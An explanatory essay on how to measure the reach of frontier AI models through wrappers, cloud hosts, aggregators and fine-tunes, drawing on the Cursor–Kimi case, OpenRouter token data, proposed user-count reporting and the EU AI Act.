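# Measuring how far a frontier AI model reaches users through fine-tunes, wrappers and intermediaries

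## What is downstream exposure, and how does a model reach people through others?

Downstream exposure is the extent to which an AI model's capability reaches users through parties other than the model's developer. For example, a programmer who chose Composer 2 in the code editor Cursor in March 2026 was using a model built on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 rivalled the best models of its time on some tests. Cursor trained it further on code and launched the result under its own name, without mentioning Kimi in the announcement. After this was reported, co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog", according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). The article also cites Bloomberg's figure of more than one million daily users for the editor.

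Cursor's figure of a million daily users is too high as a count of the people Kimi K2.5 reached through the editor, because it includes those who picked an OpenAI or Anthropic model from the menu. Some of the others probably also used Kimi outside Cursor, so a count of Kimi's users would already include them. Cursor also did a good part of the work on Composer 2, its model built on Kimi. VentureBeat reported that Lee Robinson, who runs developer education at Cursor, said the Kimi base accounted for roughly a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2.

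People reach most frontier models, meaning the few most capable at any given time, through apps that pay per request to use a model, through cloud companies and resellers, and through retrained copies. Estimating a model's total reach requires working out which model answered, how many distinct people used it, how much they used it, and how much of the original model's ability remained in the version they used.

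### The path of a request

Suppose a lawyer types a question into a contract-drafting app whose owner has no model of its own. The app's server adds some instructions to the question, sends it to someone else's model and returns the answer under the app's name. This kind of product is called a wrapper. Its server may call the model's developer directly through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. It may instead call an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them, as the cloud hosts Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud do. Or it may use an aggregator, a service that offers models from many providers through one interface and passes requests on to them. Wrappers, inference providers and aggregators are all intermediaries because they stand between the developer and the user.

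The chain has many branches. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic sells its Claude models on its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The paper counts 27 inference providers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of that year, with more than 20 of them serving some of the openly available models. OpenRouter, the largest aggregator, can choose a host for each call based on price or speed, and an app's developer can name a fallback model to use under set conditions. The lawyer's two questions that morning may therefore go to different data centres or different models.

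A single product can also give users access to one developer's models by several routes. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, which Elon Musk's company SpaceX had just bought. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* noted that programmers could still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor, either with their own OpenAI API key or through Azure or Amazon's Bedrock. OpenAI dropped the plan in December, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which uses Cursor's new name. The routes look much the same to the programmer, but each one puts the request in a different company's records.

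A request may go to a different model from the one it names. Google announced that from 1 December 2026 it would automatically send requests for two of its Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A survey of program code after that date would still find the old names.

The developer and the cloud host meter every request because they bill by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word or part of one. They keep these records private, so outsiders see only what they choose to publish. The records also track customer accounts rather than the people using them, so if the contract-drafting app has 50,000 lawyers on it, the host may still see one customer. For this reason, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) warns that a count of API accounts is likely to understate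 the number of people behind them, sometimes by a lot.

OpenRouter is unusually open: for each model, it publishes the number of tokens it has passed on and the apps that sent the most. Demirer and colleagues report that an app gets a 1% discount for letting OpenRouter use its calls in the rankings, so the list names only apps that opted in.

The only public record of which models a wrapper uses is what its owner chooses to disclose, which can range from a full list to nothing. An outsider can still buy a subscription and try fingerprinting, which means identifying a model from its responses to chosen inputs. The least transparent sellers are shadow APIs, unofficial resellers that claim to give access to a named proprietary model but don't document where their answers come from, so buyers can't be sure they are getting that model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman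 and colleagues, 2025) found that companies often join AI supply chains with little disclosure of whom they depend on or who depends on them, and that the people at the end can see little of what happens upstream.

All this applies to closed models, which stay on machines run by the developer or its partners. When other companies host an openly available model, its developer may not even have the private records. Each host keeps its own records, and no one is required to total them.

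### The path of a set of weights

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, can be downloaded and run by other people. Like any other model, it can serve requests through a host, but people also distribute it as a file and modify that file as they pass it on.

The developer releases the weights on a public site such as Hugging Face, with a licence and a page that counts downloads. Next, someone makes a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model is cheaper to run. If that person uploads the copy, it gets its own page and counter, and its downloads don't count toward the original's total. Then a company fine-tunes the model, training it further on a narrower set of examples. Quantized and fine-tuned versions are both derivatives, as are merged models and adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model), and the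 model they started from is their base model. A derivative has a public page only if its maker uploads it, and the page may not name the base model unless the maker fills in that field.

The last step is private deployment, where a company runs the model on its own servers for its own staff or customers. This may leave no public trace beyond the download, which counts once whether it serves one hobbyist or forty thousand employees. Downloads are only a proxy for use, which outsiders cannot observe, and Röttger and colleagues reject them as a measure of reach because they are too far removed from actual use. They also exclude people who host a model purely for themselves, because such users are too few to matter when the threshold is in the millions. That seems reasonable for hobbyists, but it would be a mistake to extend it to companies.

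When Cursor launched Composer 2, nothing public connected it to Kimi K2.5, the Moonshot model it was built on. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared candidate base models on internal tests, chose Kimi K2.5, trained it further on a large dataset made up mostly of code, and then applied reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in simulated sessions of its own editor. Fireworks AI, an inference provider, supplied the commercial licence. According to VentureBeat, an outside developer discovered the connection within hours from a model name that Cursor had left in the app's network traffic. The Decoder credits Moonshot employees who examined the model. Either way, the discovery took luck or expertise, and Cursor soon stopped its traffic from revealing the name. The company then built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi weights, according to *Cursor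 Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Closed models can be fine-tuned too, but the customer never receives the model file. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes how the customer uploads its data, the provider trains a special version and keeps it on its own machines, and the customer pays for each use. Harvey and Thomson Reuters built legal assistants on OpenAI models this way. The provider therefore has a complete record of these fine-tunes and how much each is used, but almost none of it is public. The provider can also shut them down. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the day GPT-5 would leave its API, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) notes that every fine-tune of GPT-5 goes on the same day. A downloaded model has no shutdown date and can stay in use for years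 after the developer has moved to something else, so old open-weight models are harder to exclude from an estimate than old closed ones.

Capability can also spread through distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs without copying its weights. Apple's assistant Siri may be an example, though accounts differ. MacTech's *Google confirms that Gemini will power the upcoming, more personalized version* (2026) quotes the head of Google Cloud on new Apple models "based on Gemini technology", and relays a report in The Information that Apple may distil Gemini into smaller models. Android Central's *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini* says that Apple trained the resulting models itself and refined them with techniques from Gemini. Yet Miller's *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI* (2026) quotes Federighi, Apple's software chief,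 telling reporters in June that "we use none of the models that Google deploys to their customers".

These statements are compatible. According to Federighi, someone who asks the new Siri a question is not interacting with any Gemini model that Google sells, so she should not count as a user of one. She may still get a fair amount of Gemini's capability. It makes sense to leave distilled models out of the user count and report the capability they carry on a separate line, with the reason stated. Adding hundreds of millions of phones to Gemini's total, or silently ignoring them, would affect the estimate far more than any other choice.

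### People, use and capability

The word "exposure" hides three different quantities.

Reach is the number of distinct people who interact directly with a model in a given period, through any channel. A daily count misses most people who use the model once a week.

Use is the amount of work the model does, measured in requests or tokens. It can be large even when reach is tiny, because a single engineer can set a program to send a model ten million documents overnight.

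Capability-weighted use adjusts the amount of use for which model answered and how good it was:

**capability-weighted use = sum over channels of (use × served share × retention)**

Use means all use in the channel, whichever model handles it. The served share is the fraction of the channel's requests that the model being measured answers. Retention is the fraction of the reference model's measured capability that remains in the deployed version. The reference is normally the model as its developer offers it. The downstream part is the sum over every channel except the developer's own.

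Retention depends on the task, and it can exceed one. Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5 to make it better at programming, and if that worked, Composer 2's retention on code is above one. Its retention on other tasks is presumably lower; Sanger told Bloomberg that the model "won't be able to write poems". A retention figure for a deployed model therefore means little without the test used to measure it.

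An invented example shows why a model's reach can be smaller than the combined audiences of the products that offer it. A model has 10 million direct users on its developer's own app. A wrapper has 6 million users and permanently assigns each of them to one model. Half of them, 3 million, get this model, and 1 million of those also use the developer's app. The model's reach is therefore 10 + 3 − 1 = 12 million. Adding the two full audiences gives 16 million, which includes 3 million people the model never served and counts 1 million others twice. Removing the people it never served but not the overlap gives 13 million. The overlap comes from multi-homing, the use of several models or providers by the same person or customer, and neither company can see it in its own records.

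To estimate use as well as the number of people reached, suppose each direct user sends 40 requests a month, each wrapper user sends 100, and the wrapper's version retains 0.9 of the model's capability. The developer's app contributes 400 million requests at full capability, assuming that it runs only this model. The wrapper handles 600 million, of which the model's capability-weighted part is 600 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 270 million. The total is 670 million, with no subtraction for overlap, because a person who uses both channels sends both sets of requests. The wrapper accounts for a quarter of the people reached and about 40% of the capability-weighted use.

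The same use can be counted more than once. The lawyer's question passes through a wrapper, an aggregator and a host, and each may log it, so one request can leave three records. To avoid this, an estimate has to count requests at only one point on each path.

The served share causes more trouble because it is a share of requests, but people read it as a share of users. If the wrapper in the example instead picked a model at random for each request, the served share would still be one half and the capability-weighted use would still be 670 million. But with 100 requests each, practically all 6 million wrapper users would get an answer from the model at some point. If a third of them also used the developer's app, as before, reach would rise from 12 million to 10 + 6 − 2 = 14 million with no extra requests.

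Press coverage of the dispute between OpenAI and Cursor confused a share of traffic with a share of customers. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that "OpenAI models serve about 5% of Cursor user traffic", as quoted by International Business Times. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported this as five percent of the tool's customers. The two shares would be equal if every programmer stuck to one model and sent the same number of requests. If each sent 20 requests a month and each request had an independent 5% chance of going to OpenAI, about 64% of them would use an OpenAI model that month (1 − 0.95²⁰). If a few heavy users made up the whole 5%, the share of customers could be under 1%. Truell's figure is valuable because companies rarely disclose a served share, but it belongs in the formula for use and provides very little information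 about reach.

Capability-weighted use treats ten requests at half capability as equal to five at full capability. This is tolerable for routine office work, but it can mislead for tasks that a model either can or cannot do. A model at half capability might be unable to find a way into a well-defended network, or it might be capable enough to succeed. Anyone worried about a particular dangerous ability should measure retention on that ability and examine each channel separately before summing them.

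### Interacting with a model and reading what it wrote

Reach covers only people who interact directly with a model. Röttger and colleagues count a person if she gives the model input and it responds. Typing into a chatbot, calling an API, uploading a document for analysis and using an image generator all qualify. Reach excludes people who read an article without knowing that a model wrote it, have their mail sorted by a spam filter, or see a generated picture in an advertisement. A customer who argues with an airline's support bot counts, but not one who gets an email that an airline employee drafted with a model.

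They exclude indirect exposure because nearly everyone online comes across some AI-made content, so every major model's audience would be the whole internet and the measure would no longer distinguish between models. This is a good argument for a measure that has to rank models, but a weaker one about where harm falls. Their main worry is that a widely used model's biases slowly shift what people believe, and a slanted article with 100,000 readers can do that just as well as 100,000 slanted chats. Estimates usually leave out such readers because no one can count them or attribute the text to a particular model, so reach is a poor upper limit on the number of people a model affects.

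### Who needs the number

Regulators are the main group that needs to know how far a model reaches. The EU's AI Act lists reach among the factors that can make a general-purpose model a systemic risk, and Röttger and colleagues wrote their study to make it measurable. They argue that a mediocre model can do damage because so many people use it, which a test of capability alone would miss.

Forecasters of adoption or harm more often need capability-weighted use, because how fast a new ability spreads through an economy depends on how much work people give to versions that still have it. A forecaster who looks only at the developer's own app will predict the spread too late if much of the use goes through wrappers, and too early if most wrappers run a cheaper model without the ability.

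A developer who finds a fault in a model also needs a list of the products that contain it. Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that let other industries isolate a bad component and replace it. The developer of a closed model can at least repair or retire the version on its own servers, and can reach the fine-tunes hosted there too. Moonshot has no such control over Kimi K2.5, whose weights are open. If those weights had a flaw that survived Cursor's retraining, Composer 2 would have inherited it, and perhaps Composer 2.5 too. A programmer using Composer 2 who read a warning from Moonshot in March 2026 would have had no reason to think it applied to her.

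## What do developers and cloud hosts know about downstream users?

The company whose computers answer a request has the most complete record of it. For each customer account, developers and cloud hosts keep a name, a billing address, the API keys (passwords that the customer's programs send with each call) and a count of the tokens that each model read and wrote. A host can quickly find out from these records how many accounts used a given model last month, what they paid and which countries they pay from, but not how many people used the model through those accounts.

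A cloud host can't work out how many people use an app from its token count alone. Suppose two accounts each put two billion tokens through the same model in a month. One belongs to a researcher who ran a program over an archive of court rulings, and the other to a homework app whose two million pupils asked about one question each. The host bills both the same amount. It could probably guess which is which, since the app gets busy after school and the researcher's program runs through the night, but it still wouldn't know how many pupils there were. Some APIs have an optional field where an app can send an anonymous code for each of its users. The host can count the pupils if the homework app fills in this field, but otherwise sees only one customer.

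The host can get users' location wrong in the same way. If the app's owner is a company in Delaware that rents servers in Virginia, the host will record American use even if every pupil is in Spain. Röttger and colleagues consider it relatively easy for a host to restrict its API count to users in the EU. This is true for account holders, but the count can be badly wrong for the people who use their apps.

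### When a cloud company sells the model

A developer that sells through a cloud company gives up part of this record. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The cloud company therefore has the customer's name, address and payment history. If it also runs the model on its own machines, it has the request log too.

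What cloud companies report to Anthropic depends on the contract. A monthly total for each model would be enough to calculate what the cloud company owes, but it would not show whether Claude had gained ten thousand small firms or one very large one. The cloud companies also compete with Anthropic, and they learn a good deal about its business. Anthropic warns investors that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and could favour their own models.

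Much of what is public about the size of sales through the three cloud companies comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times reported from the filing that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), based on an earlier confidential copy, puts cloud sales for 2025 at about $2.16 billion, or 47% of revenue. Reuters calculated that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic books those fees as an expense, so its revenue figure is close to what customers paid.

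These numbers give rough limits on how much of Anthropic's business is downstream. Everything that a cloud company sells is downstream, so 47% is a floor for 2025. Reuters also reported that customers who pay by usage brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions $789 million. If all the subscribers used Anthropic's own apps and everyone else reached Claude through another company, the downstream share would be about 83%, which is a ceiling. The real share is probably in between, because the customers who pay Anthropic directly by usage include both wrappers and engineers who use Claude for their own work.

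Cloud sales in the first half of 2026 came to roughly $7.8 billion, or 48% of the $16.3 billion total. That is a share of sales, and estimating usage from it requires a price per token. At an average of $5 per million tokens, cloud customers would have bought about 1.6 quadrillion tokens, and at $1 they would have bought five times as many. Both prices are invented, and the true average depends on which models customers chose and what discounts they got. Estimating the number of people is harder still, since one customer may spend as much in an afternoon as another does in a year.

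### Who counts as a user

Röttger and colleagues, in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, looked for a measure of reach that companies could calculate from records they already keep. They chose the number of users who send more than N requests to a specific model within a time T.

How users are counted depends on whether a website or app requires registration. If it does, each registered account counts as a user, and Röttger and colleagues expect most accounts to represent one person. If people can use the site without registering, each IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, counts as a user. This can overstate the number of users, because one person may have several addresses, for instance at home, at work and on a phone, or may use a VPN, a service that substitutes another address. It can also understate the number,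 because a whole office or school often shares one address.

For an API, the user is the account holder. Röttger and colleagues prefer counting account holders to counting API keys or calls, because one customer can create many keys and make many calls, and a key isn't tied to any one model.

They suggest a month for T and leave N open. N should be above one, so that a person who tries a model once and never returns doesn't count, but low enough to include casual users. The choice of N matters because each company applies it separately. If N is 10, someone who sends eight requests a month to the same model in each of three products sends 24 in total, but none of the three companies would report her. A user can also go unreported when one product spreads her requests over several models.

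### Adding up the reports

Röttger and colleagues propose that every sizeable company that gives people access to a general-purpose model report to an authority each month. Each report would be a spreadsheet with one line per model and separate columns for registered users, IP addresses and API users. The authority would add up the reported figures for each model and compare the total with a threshold.

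The duty to report users would fall on whoever makes the model available, whether its developer, a cloud host or a wrapper provider. It would also cover a company that runs a model on an internal network for its own staff, which makes the scheme especially useful for open-weight models. A bank that downloads a model and gives it to 40,000 employees would have to report about 40,000 users. The developer, who may not know the bank exists, would have nothing to report.

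Röttger and colleagues rely on reports from wrapper owners to add users missing from API counts. For the homework app, the host would report one API user and the app's owner would report two million people.

This works only if the wrapper is big enough to have to report. Röttger and colleagues expect to exempt companies with fewer than some thousands of users, which would leave hundreds of companies reporting, and they expect a few of these to serve most people. If so, the exemption would miss few users. But wrappers are cheap to build, and there may be many small ones. Two thousand apps with 2,000 users each would leave up to four million people uncounted, and the threshold for systemic risk that Röttger and colleagues have in mind is somewhere in the millions. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many such companies there are or how many people each one serves, so they suggest starting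 the reports several months before fixing the thresholds and adjusting the exemption until the reports cover, say, 90% of users.

### Is double counting negligible?

Röttger and colleagues name three ways in which the authority could count the same user twice. A wrapper's API account would appear in the host's report in addition to the wrapper's own users. A programmer might use both a company's chat app and its API, or a person might use the same model through several companies. They judge that the overall effect "seems negligible" but give no data.

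This is clearly right for the wrapper's account, which adds one to a count of perhaps two million. Programmers who use both the app and the API are probably few compared with the ordinary users of a popular chatbot, and a company can match their accounts if it wants to. People who use several products are a more serious problem.

Take an accountant who asks a model about recipes in its developer's app, drafts letters at work in a wrapper that her firm pays for, and uses a spreadsheet assistant built on the same model. Three companies each report one user, and the authority adds three to the total. It has no means of noticing, because the reports contain only counts. In general:

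**total of the reports = reach × average number of reports in which each person appears**

Double counting is negligible only if the average number of products per user is close to one. If a model has 10 million users, and 9 million use it in one product and 1 million in two, the reported user counts add up to 11 million, a 10% overcount that most people would accept. If 5 million use it in one product, 3 million in two and 2 million in three, the counts add up to 17 million, a 70% overcount.

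I know of nothing that settles which of these is closer to the truth.

The best argument for Röttger and colleagues' position is that they count each version of a model separately. Someone who uses OpenAI's models in three products may well be using three different versions, and would then count once for each. The argument is weaker for a popular flagship model that many products adopt at the same time.

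The authority could bound the error even without knowing the overlap. Excluding the people whom the exemptions leave uncounted, a model's reach must lie between the largest single report and the sum of all reports. If the developer's app reports 10 million users and two wrappers report 2 million and 1 million, reach is between 10 and 13 million, and double counting hardly matters. If thirteen wrappers report 1 million each, the sum is the same, but reach could be anywhere between 1 and 13 million. The claim is therefore fairly safe for a model that most people use in its developer's own app, but unsafe for one that reaches people mainly through other companies' products.

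If double counting inflated every model's total by the same proportion, an authority could raise its threshold to compensate. But a model built into many products will have more double counting than one with a single popular app, so its total could exceed that of a rival that reaches more people. Companies could prevent this by sending the authority scrambled email addresses to match. That would intrude on privacy much more than a monthly count, and it would still count someone twice if they registered with one address at home and another at work.

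OpenAI introduced a partial solution for its own models, "Sign in with ChatGPT", at its developer conference in September 2026. It lets people connect their OpenAI account to other companies' apps, such as Notion, and use their ChatGPT allowance there (Engadget, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*, 2026). *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the event, reports that the feature covers the products of 16 partners. When someone signs in to Notion this way, OpenAI can presumably charge the request to her own account, whereas it would otherwise see only Notion's. It could then recognise her as a person it already counts in ChatGPT, but under the reporting scheme Notion would count her as well.

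### The AI Act's two counts

The EU's AI Act relies on simpler numbers. Its Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes once the developer or others have made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no threshold. According to RTR, Austria's communications regulator, companies whose models are classified as posing systemic risks must identify, assess and mitigate those risks.

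Ten thousand business users could be self-employed translators or banks, so that number is very different from the millions of people Röttger and colleagues have in mind. If a single wrapper served a model to 20 million Europeans, the model might have just one registered business user, and the presumption would not apply. Any assessment of the model's reach would then depend on whether people who register with the wrapper count as registered end-users of the model. According to Röttger and colleagues, a late draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI took the broader view, listing the number of people using any system that contains the model among the possible sources of risk.

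The words "made available" could also make the presumption very easy to meet, because read literally they cover firms that could use a model as well as those that do. A large cloud company might meet the presumption on the day it adds a model to its catalogue, if more than 10,000 European firms already have accounts that give them access.

The Commission can now ask for user counts under its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). There is no public sign so far that it has obtained any this way. The final Code does not set up regular reporting of these numbers. According to the unofficial copy in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), developers who sign it agree to keep documentation on each model and give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the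 parts it needs on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose. The AI Office must keep the answers confidential, so outsiders might learn nothing even if the Commission did collect the numbers.

The Code's documentation duties also exempt many open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk. A model that might pose one because of its reach therefore stays exempt until someone shows that it does. Even without the exemption, its developer may not have figures on its reach. Röttger and colleagues would get them from the companies that host the model, but they leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand monthly reports from those companies.

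### What developers publish

OpenAI's best-known user figure is for its own app, ChatGPT. *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's summary of its September conference, puts the company's audience at 1.2 billion users, and Engadget quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying that this many people use ChatGPT every week. The figure leaves out people who use OpenAI's models only through other companies' products. It also doesn't measure the reach of any one model, since ChatGPT runs several. In an estimate of downstream exposure, it is mainly useful as the count of direct users.

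Anthropic's filing lists more than 950 customers that paid at least $100,000 in the twelve months to the end of September 2025, and more than 11,900 a year later, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. About 250 organisations spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. These counts don't show how many people use Claude, since a customer might be a bank whose staff use it at work or a wrapper with millions of users of its own. The twelvefold growth is also a poor guide to growth in reach, because a software firm that spent $60,000 one year can pass $100,000 the next if the same fifty engineers give Claude longer tasks.

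OpenAI is also making its customers' spending harder to interpret. 赛博禅心 reports that OpenAI has opened a marketplace where companies can use money they have already committed to it to buy software from 32 partners. A dollar committed to OpenAI may therefore pay for a partner's product, and the amount of model use it buys will depend on that product.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared how much 13 AI companies disclose about their flagship models, from training data to effects on society. The researchers asked the companies to report on their practices, but had to gather the information themselves for six of them. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. Use of the models after release and its economic impact were among the least disclosed topics, along with training data and computing power.

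| Companies | Overall score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 on average (IBM 95) |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 on average |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 on average (Midjourney and xAI 14 each) |

The scores cover much more than downstream use, so a high score doesn't prove that a company publishes good usage figures. Still, it is discouraging that the middle group includes Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Amazon and Google, which hold many of the records of Claude's cloud customers. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues found that developers of open models score higher on the whole, but largely because of IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, average 30.

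The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has worsened. Part of the drop may come from changes to the test, because they rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added new ones on usage data. The decline is probably real, since they give examples of companies that stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, but its size is uncertain.

Developers and cloud hosts have ordinary commercial reasons for not disclosing this information. A table of tokens by customer would show rivals which wrappers are growing and which customers to approach with a better price. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Tanjaya and Pratt recommend that companies share usage information, including information on downstream applications. The obstacles they list include misaligned incentives and the lack of a common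 standard for what to report. Usage information is harder to collect for open models because so many different parties run them, and Tanjaya and Pratt call for research into how it could be done.

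## What do token counts from model marketplaces show?

Developers and cloud hosts publish so little that researchers rely heavily on OpenRouter, the aggregator that does publish its traffic. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) notes that data on market shares are difficult to obtain. It cites Demirer and colleagues, who worked mainly from OpenRouter's public pages, on the turnover among leading models. These pages report measured use, which is rare, but they cover only customers who choose to go through OpenRouter.

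### What OpenRouter records

When an app sends a request through OpenRouter, the provider that answers it reports the number of tokens processed, and OpenRouter deducts the cost from the app's credits. According to OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company logs the time, the model used and the token counts, but it logs the text only if the customer agrees.

OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) shows weekly token counts for the leading models, along with the top models for each kind of task and the top apps. Demirer and colleagues used each model's own page to collect the number of requests, the tokens the model read and wrote over the last 90 days, and the tokens that each of its ten largest providers handled. An outsider can see how much of OpenRouter's Claude traffic went to Anthropic's own service and how much to Amazon or Google. The split may not hold elsewhere, because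 OpenRouter's software picks the provider unless the customer names one.

Tokens vary in how much work they represent. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) includes reasoning tokens in a model's output count, so a model that reasons at length rises in the rankings without answering more questions.

Developers also sometimes test unreleased models on OpenRouter under a false name. OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 there as "Optimus Alpha", which Demirer and colleagues treat as a separate model, so their total for GPT-4.1 is too low.

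### Which apps appear on a model's page

According to OpenRouter's *App Attribution*, an app appears in the rankings only if it sends its web address with each request. The app then gets a public page that charts the models it uses. Each model's page also lists the apps that use that model most, which is the nearest thing to a public register of the model's wrappers.

The app's page may be even more useful, because it gives an estimate of the served share. If an app sent 100 billion tokens through OpenRouter last month and 60 billion went to one model, that model's share was 60%, measured in tokens rather than requests. The estimate covers only what the app sends through OpenRouter. If a wrapper buys from Anthropic directly and keeps OpenRouter as a backup, its mix of models on OpenRouter could be very different from its overall mix.

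According to OpenRouter's current documentation, its rankings use token counts from every request, and customers get a 1% discount for letting the company use their prompts and answers to improve its product. The totals for each model should therefore include tokens from customers who declined the discount. Demirer and colleagues instead describe the discount as payment for letting OpenRouter use an app's calls in its rankings.

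The apps on the list are still a self-selected group, because sending the address is voluntary. A developer who wants publicity for a new coding tool will send it, but a wrapper's owner may withhold it to avoid revealing whose model the wrapper sells.

A named app may also be software that many unrelated people run. Simon Willison, a programmer, wrote a plugin that connects his command-line tool to OpenRouter and identifies the tool by its web address. The resulting page combines the token counts of everyone who uses the plugin, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*. For the month to 4 August 2025, it showed 480 million tokens for one small model, Qwen3 14B, and he guessed that a single person was behind much of that use.

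### How much of the traffic goes to open models?

Aubakirova and colleagues had access to OpenRouter's internal records, covering more than 100 trillion tokens. Some of the researchers work for OpenRouter and the others for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. From November 2024 to November 2025, open-weight models averaged about 27% of weekly tokens, split almost evenly between Chinese models and those from elsewhere. By late 2025, open-weight models' share had reached about a third.

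Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the open share stayed below 30%, but in their own chart for 2025 it rises from about 25% in January to 45% in August. It falls back to 25% by December, after xAI's closed Grok Code Fast 1 became popular. The two studies therefore differ on the end of the year, possibly because Demirer and colleagues leave free requests out of some of their analyses.

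Newer data suggest that the 30% figure is out of date. *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと* (一色, 2026), a Japanese trade article, gives a total of about 115 trillion tokens for the week to 6 September 2026 and lists the top ten models. Four of the ten come from DeepSeek and Z.ai, which both publish the weights of their main models, and these four accounted for 33 trillion tokens, or 29% of the total. If every model in the top ten except OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was open-weight, the open-weight share was at least 55%.

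A single week is a poor basis for any such figure. Tencent's Hy4 preview ranked first after growing 379% in seven days, and two of the top ten models were free. In late August, Ox Alpha, a free model from an undisclosed developer, reportedly reached 17.5 trillion tokens a week within days of its release. Grok Code Fast 1 rose similarly a year earlier, when the coding app Roo Code offered it for free. Someone estimating a model's normal use should average over a couple of months and check whether anyone was offering it for free.

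### What the Azure data add

Demirer and colleagues, two of whom work for Microsoft, also had Microsoft Azure records of each firm's daily token use on each model from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure's customers are probably older and larger companies than OpenRouter's, which are mostly app developers. Azure is also much bigger. It processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter processed in the whole year.

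Some patterns appear on both OpenRouter and Azure. Most use goes to models well below the best available. In December 2025, 90% of tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring about 0.6 or lower on an index of test results, while the top model scored above 0.7. Different models also lead in different fields, and customers move quickly when a better version comes out. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared on OpenRouter, it gained almost exactly as much traffic as its predecessor lost. On Azure, the share of firms using the two most popular models fell steeply after GPT-4o arrived.

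The Azure data can't be used to confirm OpenRouter's split between open and closed models or between developers, because Azure didn't offer Claude during those two years and the only widely used models it did offer were OpenAI's. A firm that moved from GPT-4o to Claude would have disappeared from the data.

All the evidence on multi-homing, where a firm uses more than one model, comes from Azure. The share of firms using a single model in a given month fell from more than 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than 50% in mid-2025. Most firms that used several models still sent over 90% of their tokens to one, although a substantial minority sent at least 15% to a second. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms are mostly experimenting.

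A firm that runs GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon looks like a single-model firm, which makes multi-homing seem rarer than it is. The error runs the other way when a firm replaces GPT-4 with GPT-4o halfway through a month and is counted as using two models. Small firms also count as much as large ones, so if the largest customers spread their requests more widely, most tokens could come from firms that use several models even though most firms use one.

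Demirer and colleagues have since published a journal version (2026), without one of the two Microsoft co-authors. Its abstract refers only to OpenRouter data and does not cover multi-homing, so the working paper remains the source for these numbers.

The token counts support an estimate that assumes an ordinary company's internal tool sends nearly everything to one model. They don't support that assumption for a product with a menu of models, since Demirer and colleagues also found that users of the same coding app choose different models at the same time. They also don't show whether one person uses a model through several products, which was the unsolved problem in adding up companies' user counts.

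### Is OpenRouter representative?

Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter's traffic a "representative cross-section" of how people use language models, citing its hundreds of models, its millions of users, and the fact that more than half of its use is billed outside the United States. Demirer and colleagues warn against treating the shares they report as shares of the global market.

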